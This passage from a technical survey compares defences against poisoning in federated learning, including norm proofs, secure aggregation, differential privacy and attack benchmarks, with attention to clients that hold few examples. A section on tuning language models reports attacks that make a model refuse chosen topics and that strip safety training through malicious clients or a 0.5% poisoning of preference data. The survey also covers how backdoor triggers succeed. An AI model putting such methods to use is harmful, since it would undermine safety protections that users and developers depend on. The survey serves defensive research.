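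In principle, cryptography can compute any robust rule on hidden inputs, but comparisons and sorting are slow. The BREA system runs a variant of Krum this way. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that BREA reveals the distances between all pairs of updates. With one example per client, a distance of zero would suggest that two people hold the same example. BREA is also slow, taking more than three minutes per round for 250 clients and 1,000 parameters.

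### Proving that a hidden update is small

Limiting the length of each update takes fewer computing resources. The client sends a zero-knowledge proof and a commitment, which hides the update and prevents the client from changing it later. The server can use the proof to check that the hidden update is no longer than a limit C without learning anything else about it.

RoFL adds such proofs to secure aggregation. The client has to prove that the squares of its parameters add up to at most C² and that each parameter is small. Without the second proof, a malicious client could choose values so large that the sum of their squares wraps around, as in the arithmetic modulo 100, and appears small.

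EIFFeL instead has clients check one another. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update passes the server's check, into shares, so that a small group of other clients can't learn anything from the shares they hold. The clients verify the shares, and the server combines their findings in a way that corrects false reports. This works if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. The server can use any fixed check that can be written as additions and multiplications, including a comparison with an update from trusted data. A check could be intrusive, for example by testing whether a client has used a certain word, but checks are public, so clients can refuse to take part.

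*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) proves that client updates meet norm limits in 3 rounds of communication, compared with 9 to 13 for the best comparable earlier protocol.

| System | Example | Time per client | Data per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 262,000 parameters | 157 seconds | 75 MB |
| EIFFeL | 10,000 parameters, 100 clients | 11 seconds | 132 MB |
| Armadillo | about 16,000 parameters | 15 seconds | 0.66 MB |

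The hardware differs between the rows, so the times are only roughly comparable. On a weaker machine, RoFL's proof took 514 seconds. In all three systems, the server learns the sum of the updates and whether each one passed the check.

The amount of data each EIFFeL client handles grows with the square of the number of clients if the malicious fraction stays the same, so with 1,000 clients each would handle about 13 GB in the same example. RoFL's server needs about 20 seconds per client to verify the proofs, or more than five hours of computation for 1,000 clients, although it can spread this over many machines. Armadillo's server needs about 15 milliseconds per client. Ma and colleagues consider very large models out of scope, but a prompt with about 2,000 parameters would fit easily, and each client would need about two seconds to generate its proof.

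Large cohorts create another problem for RoFL. According to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, RoFL has to abandon a round if even one update is invalid, because the masks cancel only when every update is included. If 1% of clients are malicious, 38% of 48-client cohorts contain at least one, as do practically all cohorts of 1,000. EIFFeL and Armadillo remove the invalid updates and continue. Armadillo's privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, but EIFFeL also protects clients' privacy against a server that doesn't.

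RoFL can save time by checking only some of the parameters, if the limit applies to each parameter separately. The server picks them at random after the clients have committed to their updates. If at least 0.5% of the parameters in a malicious update exceed the limit, about 3,700 checks have only a one in 100 million chance of missing it. Checking a sample cut the client's time for 262,000 parameters from 154 seconds to 9. But an attack on a rare word might need to change far fewer parameters. If a model has 5 million parameters and the attacker exceeds the limit in only 100 of them, 3,700 checks miss the attack 93% of the time.

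In the verifiable system that Lesaignoux and colleagues published in 2026, the server still sees every update in plain form, and proofs let clients and outside auditors check that it applied the robust rule correctly. Auditors learn neither the updates nor how many the server rejected. The proofs take minutes and hundreds of megabytes, which may be acceptable for a few hospitals. The rule keeps updates that point in nearly the same direction as the average. In the running example with σ² = 100 and τ² = 1, if the average gradient has length 1, an honest one-example client's gradient has a cosine of only about 0.1 with it. A threshold that suits large clients would reject nearly all such gradients.

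### What a norm limit buys

Suppose 1,000 clients take part in each round and every update has length at most C. If 1% of the clients push in the same direction with full force, they move the average by

$$\frac{10\,C}{1{,}000}=0.01\,C.$$

The other 990 clients also send noise. If their errors point in independent random directions, the noise in the average has a typical length of at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{990}\,C}{1{,}000}\approx 0.032\,C.$$

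In one round, the noise can therefore be larger than the attack's push. But over R rounds, the push adds up to 0.01CR, while the noise grows only to 0.032C√R. The two are equal after about ten rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the push totals 10C and the noise about C.

With S clients per round and a small malicious fraction α, the two become equal after about 1/(α²S) rounds. If α is 1%, this takes about 100 rounds with 100 clients per round, and about one round with 10,000.

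The calculation assumes that honest errors are independent between clients and between rounds. If the same clients return with the same few examples, their sampling errors largely repeat, and the noise can also grow in proportion to R. It also compares the total lengths of the noise and the push. If the noise is spread evenly over 2,048 parameters, only about 0.0007C of it lies in the attacker's direction, and the push is 14 times as large as that component in the first round.

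Honest updates also counteract the attack. As the model moves away from its optimum, the average honest gradient grows and pulls it back. The attack and this pull balance when the average honest gradient has a length of about αC/(1 − α), or 0.01C in this example. The damage therefore depends on how small the server can make C without shortening honest updates. With σ² = 100 and τ² = 1, a typical honest client's gradient has length 10 with one example per client and 1.4 with 100. If C equals this length, the attacker can hold the model at a point where the average honest gradient has length about 0.1 with one example per client and 0.014 with 100. Like the other robust rules, a limit on length thus gives less protection when clients have little data. It also distorts the average if honest clients have to shorten many of their updates.

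In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments, a single client could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. Limiting the norm of each update stopped this. With hardly any loss of accuracy, the limit could also stop a client that attacked in every round from changing how the model classified common inputs, but it was much less effective for rare inputs.

### Sums over small groups

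The server can keep more of a robust rule's protection if it is allowed to see sums over small groups of clients. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) divides the clients into random groups and runs secure aggregation inside each one. The server then applies a robust rule to the group averages, as in bucketing, but the contents of each bucket are hidden from it. The method needs no proofs, and each client shares masks only with its own group.

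Larger groups hide each client better but tolerate fewer malicious clients. Zhu and colleagues propose a bucketing protocol, which they also suggest combining with secure aggregation. It splits m clients into roughly 2αm groups, where α is the fraction of clients that are malicious, so each group has about 1/(2α) members. That is 50 clients per group at α = 1% but only 5 at α = 10%. In both cases, about 40% of the groups contain at least one malicious client. If each client holds one example, a group of five gives the server an average over five examples, which may not be enough to stop it from reconstructing them.

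Grouping can also reduce robustness. Zhu and colleagues tested iterative filtering with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and found that it worked less well on group averages than on individual updates.

The 2021 clustering method repeats the grouping several times per round to reduce variance. This could undo the privacy protection if clients send the same update each time. With 1,000 clients in groups of 10, the first grouping gives the server 100 equations, one for each group's sum, and each later grouping can add as many as 99 independent equations. After 11 groupings, the server could have enough equations to solve for all 1,000 updates.

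Small groups are also more exposed to collusion. Zhu and colleagues assume that the server doesn't control any clients. If it controlled 10% of them, the other four members of an honest client's group of five would all be under its control about once in 10,000 groupings. In a group of two, the other member would be under its control about once in ten groupings.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner can't read its memory. Clients verify which program is running there and encrypt their updates for it. The program can apply any robust rule to the individual updates and release only the result. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention SEAR as a system of this kind.

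A trusted hardware enclave can run the aggregation rule on unencrypted updates, which avoids computationally heavy proofs. If the enclave works as intended, the server learns only the aggregate. However, clients have to trust the manufacturer and the program, and the protection fails if timing or memory access patterns leak information. The aggregation rule is still biased on small samples.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

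Differential privacy limits how much any one participant can change the trained model. In the user-level version, the system clips each client's update to a maximum length of C, sums the updates, and adds random noise with standard deviation zC to every parameter of the sum. A larger z gives more privacy. When each client has only one example, user-level and example-level privacy are the same.

In its simplest form, the guarantee says that adding or removing one client multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. An outcome can be "the model contains this backdoor", so the guarantee also limits poisoning. For k clients acting together, it weakens to

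$$P(\text{outcome with the group})\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,P(\text{outcome without it}).$$

Suppose ε = 1 and the model would misbehave in a certain way with probability 0.1% if nobody attacked. One malicious client can raise this to at most 0.27%, three to 2% and five to about 15%. With seven or more, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee. With Gaussian noise, the bound also includes a small probability, usually called δ, which grows with the number of malicious clients too. Differential privacy therefore protects against a few colluding clients, but not against 1% of a million clients.

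The limit on influence applies only if malicious clients' updates are actually clipped. Under secure aggregation the server can't clip them, so it needs norm proofs or trusted hardware. Lycklama and colleagues note that RoFL can be combined with differential privacy in this way.

Noise costs accuracy, especially in large models. After averaging over S clients, its typical length is

$$\frac{z\,C\sqrt d}{S}.$$

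With z = 1 and 1,000 clients per round, the length of the noise in the average is about 0.045C for a prompt with 2,048 parameters and about 2.2C for the next-word model with almost 5 million. The average of the clipped updates is at most C long, so in the larger model the noise is more than twice as long as that average can be. With 100,000 clients per round, the noise in the larger model falls to 0.022C. If clients don't trust the server and each adds enough noise to hide its own update, the noise in the average is √S times as large, or about 32 times for 1,000 clients. Lycklama and colleagues consider this impractical in many situations.

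Much of the harm probably falls on users with unusual data. If only one client in a cohort of 1,000 has a certain word, that client can move the average by at most 0.001C, which equals the noise in a single parameter at z = 1. The model then has little chance of learning the word from that client, whether the client is honest or malicious.

### Protections in deployed systems

Google reported in 2023 that it had trained all of Gboard's neural next-word models with differential privacy. By then it had trained more than twenty keyboard models this way, two of them also with secure aggregation.

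Companies mostly run federated learning with a single server. With two independent servers, clients could split each update between the servers, which would make checking hidden updates much more efficient. But Lycklama and colleagues learned from industry that organisations have struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running the second server.

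## What attack and defence experiments show, and for which client sizes

Most poisoning experiments give each client hundreds or thousands of examples, so they offer little direct evidence about clients with fewer than ten. Kamp and colleagues' tests with 8 images per client had no attackers, and Allouah and colleagues' regression with one data point per client had only seven honest clients.

### Attacks on the first robust rules

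Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, showed that attackers could greatly damage models trained with Krum, the median or the trimmed mean. This is consistent with the guarantees for these rules, because the guarantees leave out constant factors. The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and all took part in every round. In each round, a client took one step on a batch of at most 32 examples (64 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photos). To make clients differ, the experimenters divided them into one group per class and gave each group half of its class's examples.

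The malicious clients worked together to push the model in the opposite direction from honest training. The table shows the test error (%) of neural networks without and with an attack by clients that had access only to their own data.

| Dataset | Examples per client | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 11 → 75 | 6 → 14 | 6 → 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 16 → 90 | 10 → 26 | 9 → 21 |
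| CH-MNIST (images of tissue) | 40 | 29 → 73 | 17 → 69 | 17 → 57 |
| Breast cancer records | 4.55 | 3 → 17 | 2 → 14 | 3 → 17 |

The breast cancer test is a rare case of an attack on clients with fewer than ten examples each. The task has only two classes, so sending half of each class to each group amounts to a random split. Honest clients therefore differed only because their samples were small. The attack raised the error roughly sixfold, adding 14 to 16 mistakes on 114 test records.

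The damage was smaller than on most of the other datasets, so this result doesn't show that small clients are more exposed. Fang and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on input size, which is 30 numbers for a breast cancer record and 4,096 for a tissue image. The number of examples per client also varies between tasks, so the table can't separate its effect from that of input size.

Clients that only swapped labels usually did much less harm. On MNIST, the error was 10% with Krum and 7% with the trimmed mean, but 16% with the median.

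*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents attacks that defeated newer defences: centered clipping (with and without bucketing), FLDetector and FLAME. FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise.

### A benchmark of 17 defences

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security.) They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Either 20 or 50 clients took part in every round, so each client had between 1,000 and 3,000 images.

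The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST, averaged over the model poisoning attacks, when clients took one step per round. DnC is a form of iterative filtering that takes less computation and uses a random subset of the parameters.

| Defence | Random split | Uneven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 | 47.0 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| Krum after bucketing | 52.1 | 26.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 |
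| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 |
| FLAME | 94.4 | 55.0 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 |

Only FLTrust, which uses trusted data at the server, performed well when clients had different classes. Krum and the trimmed mean were no better than the plain average in that case, and bucketing made Krum worse.

The column for uneven classes gives a rough idea of what might happen with very small clients. Zhang and colleagues drew each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. If that parameter applies to each of the ten classes, as is usual, class proportions vary as much between clients as in random samples of 10 × 0.5 + 1 = 6 examples. A client with only six images would also send a noisier update, because so few images would represent each class. But a system with small clients can include many more of them in each round.

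FLTrust did less well against attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, these succeeded 46% of the time on average against FLTrust and 9% against Krum. Backdoors on rare kinds of input succeeded 60% of the time on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences. Attackers normally poisoned 20 of every 64 images. A client with fewer than ten examples would have to reuse them to poison 20.

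A defence's score also depends on how well the attack is tuned. On CIFAR-10, the "a little is enough" attack lowered average accuracy only from 71% to 70%, while sending random noise lowered it to 50%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small drop to the first attack's standard setting, which was too weak for this dataset.

### Attackers that do not coordinate

In most of these attacks, malicious clients share information. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested an attack in which each malicious client works alone and sees only its own data and the global models it receives. In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious and all clients took part in every round.

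The MNIST experiment used a small fully connected network and 100 clients, each holding 600 randomly assigned images. The attack lowered accuracy by 81 points under plain averaging, 79 with FLAME, 15 with the trimmed mean, 12.5 with Multi-Krum (which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest), 12 with the median and 7 with FLTrust. Several clustering defences, including FLAME, failed even when only 5% of clients were malicious.

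One test used 30 real clients, people whose phones recorded their movements, with 201 to 299 training examples each. When six of them were malicious and the model was a linear classifier, the loss was 60 points with plain averaging, 12 with the median and 2 with FLTrust.

Mouri and colleagues also ran the attack on the same shopping dataset with 100 clients and with 10,000. This comes close to varying n while holding mn fixed. Splitting the roughly 157,000 training examples evenly gives each client about 1,570 examples when there are 100 clients and about 16 when there are 10,000. Both tests used the same type of network and 20% malicious clients. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

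| Defence | 100 clients, all in every round | 10,000 clients, 100 per round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| Median | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| FoolsGold | 56.0 | 10.6 |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 2.9 |

The losses for the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum are larger with small clients, as theory predicts, but in the larger system the number of malicious clients also varies from round to round. More than 20 clients are malicious in about 44% of rounds, so a trimmed mean that removes 20 values at each end could do worse even if n made no difference.

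For all ten defences tested, the reported accuracy without an attack is exactly 0.25 points higher with 10,000 clients than with 100. Separate training runs would almost never produce the same difference ten times, so at least some of these figures are probably wrong, and the comparison is weak evidence until someone repeats it.

### Splitting a trigger or adding attackers

A distributed backdoor divides a trigger, such as a pattern of four small bars, among several malicious clients. Earlier studies found this more effective than a single attacker using the whole trigger, but Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, point out that those studies both divided the trigger and added more attackers.

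They tested the effects of adding attackers and dividing the trigger separately, with 100 clients, of which the server picked ten at random per round. The clients had 500 to 600 images each on average, with class proportions again drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. The models ranged from small fully connected networks to a ResNet18. Going from one attacker to four, all using the whole trigger, raised the backdoor's success rate by 7.5 to 64.6 points on average, depending on the dataset, the model and when they measured it. Dividing the trigger among the same four attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same amount of tuning.

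The number of malicious updates seems to matter more than the number of attackers. In one test, a single client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of four clients that attacked once each. If each phone takes part only once, the attacker would need four phones to send four malicious updates.

The finding that extra attackers matter more than a divided trigger probably also holds for small clients, but the size of the effect may differ. On CIFAR-10, a malicious client put its trigger on 5 of every 64 images, or about 40 in one pass through its data. If attackers can only alter their own data, eight clients with five examples each are needed to supply 40 such images.

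### How many malicious clients are realistic?

In the MNIST tests by Fang and colleagues, attacks became effective when more than 10–15% of clients were malicious. In a system with a million phones, that is at least 100,000. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) questioned how much poisoning harms production systems. According to Mouri and colleagues, the paper argues that coordinating so many devices is too costly and too easy to detect, and that plain FedAvg protects real systems well enough.

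Mouri and colleagues disagree because their attack needs no coordination, so malware could infect phones and then act on each one independently. But the attacker would still have to infect 50,000 phones to control 5% of a million. Zhang and colleagues object that Shejwalkar's team tested only small numbers of malicious clients, which left the effect of larger groups unclear.

Fake clients require fewer resources because an attacker can run many of them on emulators, but a server that verifies devices may detect them. For hospitals, Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks unrealistic because an attacker would have to break into several well-protected networks. But when only five hospitals take part, a single compromised one makes up 20% of the clients.

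In some experiments, attackers make up a much larger share of each round than of the client population. In one setting that Lian and colleagues tested, ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and these always included all four attackers, so attackers were 4% of the population but 40% of each round. Of 15 sampled papers that use a well-known distributed backdoor attack as a test, eight don't say whether the server picked the attackers at random or included them in every round.

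The critics have a strong case about attacks that aim to ruin a model for everyone, at least in large phone systems where fake clients are hard to create. Their case is weaker for backdoors on rare inputs. In experiments by Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, these could work when 0.5–1% of users were malicious, which is still 5,000 to 10,000 phones in a million.

Both sides rely mainly on percentages measured with large clients. In the MNIST tests with a 10–15% threshold, each update came from a batch of 32 images. With two examples per update, a malicious client could push four times as far without standing out. If the damage depends mainly on how far each client can push, 2.5–4% of clients might be enough. None of these experiments tested this extrapolation from theory.

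### Poisoning the tuning of language models

Developers can also use federated learning to tune a language model on clients' instructions and answers. Attackers may then try to weaken the model's safety training or misuse it. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) covers an attack that misuses safety training to teach a model to refuse requests about chosen topics or groups of people. Each client had 500 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, 3% of which were for safety training. Refusals on the chosen topics increased as the share of malicious clients rose from 1% to 20%, whether attackers altered their data or their updates. At 20%, the model also became less helpful and less safe in general, because fewer clients supplied honest examples.

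Other attackers target safety directly. *FedDetox* (2026) cites a study in which malicious clients undermined a shared model's safety training by adding harmful instructions. Standard robust aggregation did not prevent this. In another study it cites, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If all clients have the same amount of data, 0.5% equals one fully poisoned client in 200, for any n.

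*FedDetox*, a recent defence, removes harmful examples on the client's own device before training. It doesn't compare clients, so it could also work for a client with very few examples. However, it is meant for people who unknowingly hold harmful text, and a malicious client could skip the filter. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) uses small classifiers, called probes, to examine how a client's training changed the model's parameters. According to the paper, existing filters and robust aggregation rules are often unstable on the large updates of language models.

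Small clients could make it harder to preserve safety training even without an attack. If 3% of examples are safety training and they are spread at random, about 74% of clients with ten examples have none. A median-like rule might then discard safety training, as it does rare words. To avoid this, clients would need at least about 23 examples each, so that more than half of them have a safety example. The Alpaca experiments would not reveal this problem, because practically every client with 500 examples has some.

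### A test that isolates client size

Raj and colleagues note that studies use such different datasets, splits and attack settings that their results are hard to compare. None of the experiments described here cleanly varies the number of examples per client (n) while holding the total amount of data (mn) fixed. Yu and Fang varied n from 30 to 120 but kept the number of clients the same, so the total rose with n.

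Fang and colleagues found that their attack on MNIST became stronger as they increased the number of clients. They suggest that the attackers' estimates improved because there were also more malicious clients to learn from. If they divided the same 60,000 images each time, the number of images per client, n, fell as well. But the batch size was always 32, so a smaller n did not make individual updates noisier.

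A decisive test could randomly divide the MNIST training images among clients of different sizes. The table shows four settings, each with 6,000 images per round and 10% of clients malicious.

| Examples per client (n) | Clients (m) | Clients per round | Malicious clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 600 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 600 | 60 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 300 | 200 | 20 | 2 |

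Each client would take one step on all its examples, and exactly 10% of the clients in every cohort would be malicious, so that their share doesn't vary by chance. Two predictions would help check the experiment. Without an attack, plain averaging should perform almost identically in all four settings, because every round uses 6,000 random images. If malicious clients only swap labels, the damage to the plain average should also be the same in all four, because the result depends only on the pooled examples.

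Robust rules and attacks tailored to the normal range of updates should give different results. If malicious updates are one standard deviation from the honest average, they should shift the plain average about 17 times as far at n = 1 as at n = 300, because the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√n and √300 is about 17.

Cohort size also changes in this design, and some defences depend on it. A second series could keep 20 clients in every round, but the average of the honest clients' updates would then become noisier as n falls. A third series could fix the number of malicious clients instead of their share, since an attacker with 20 phones controls 10% of 200 clients but 0.03% of 60,000.

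Experimenters could use the handwriting in FEMNIST to include real differences between people. They could compare 355 writers with 100 characters each to 3,550 writers with about 10 each, which keeps the total number of characters the same.

They would also need to tune every attack and defence separately for each n. When Lian and colleagues used settings chosen for the whole trigger, dividing the trigger seemed to lower the backdoor's success rate by up to 56 percentage points on small convolutional networks. Once they tuned both versions equally, the divided trigger did slightly better than the whole one.
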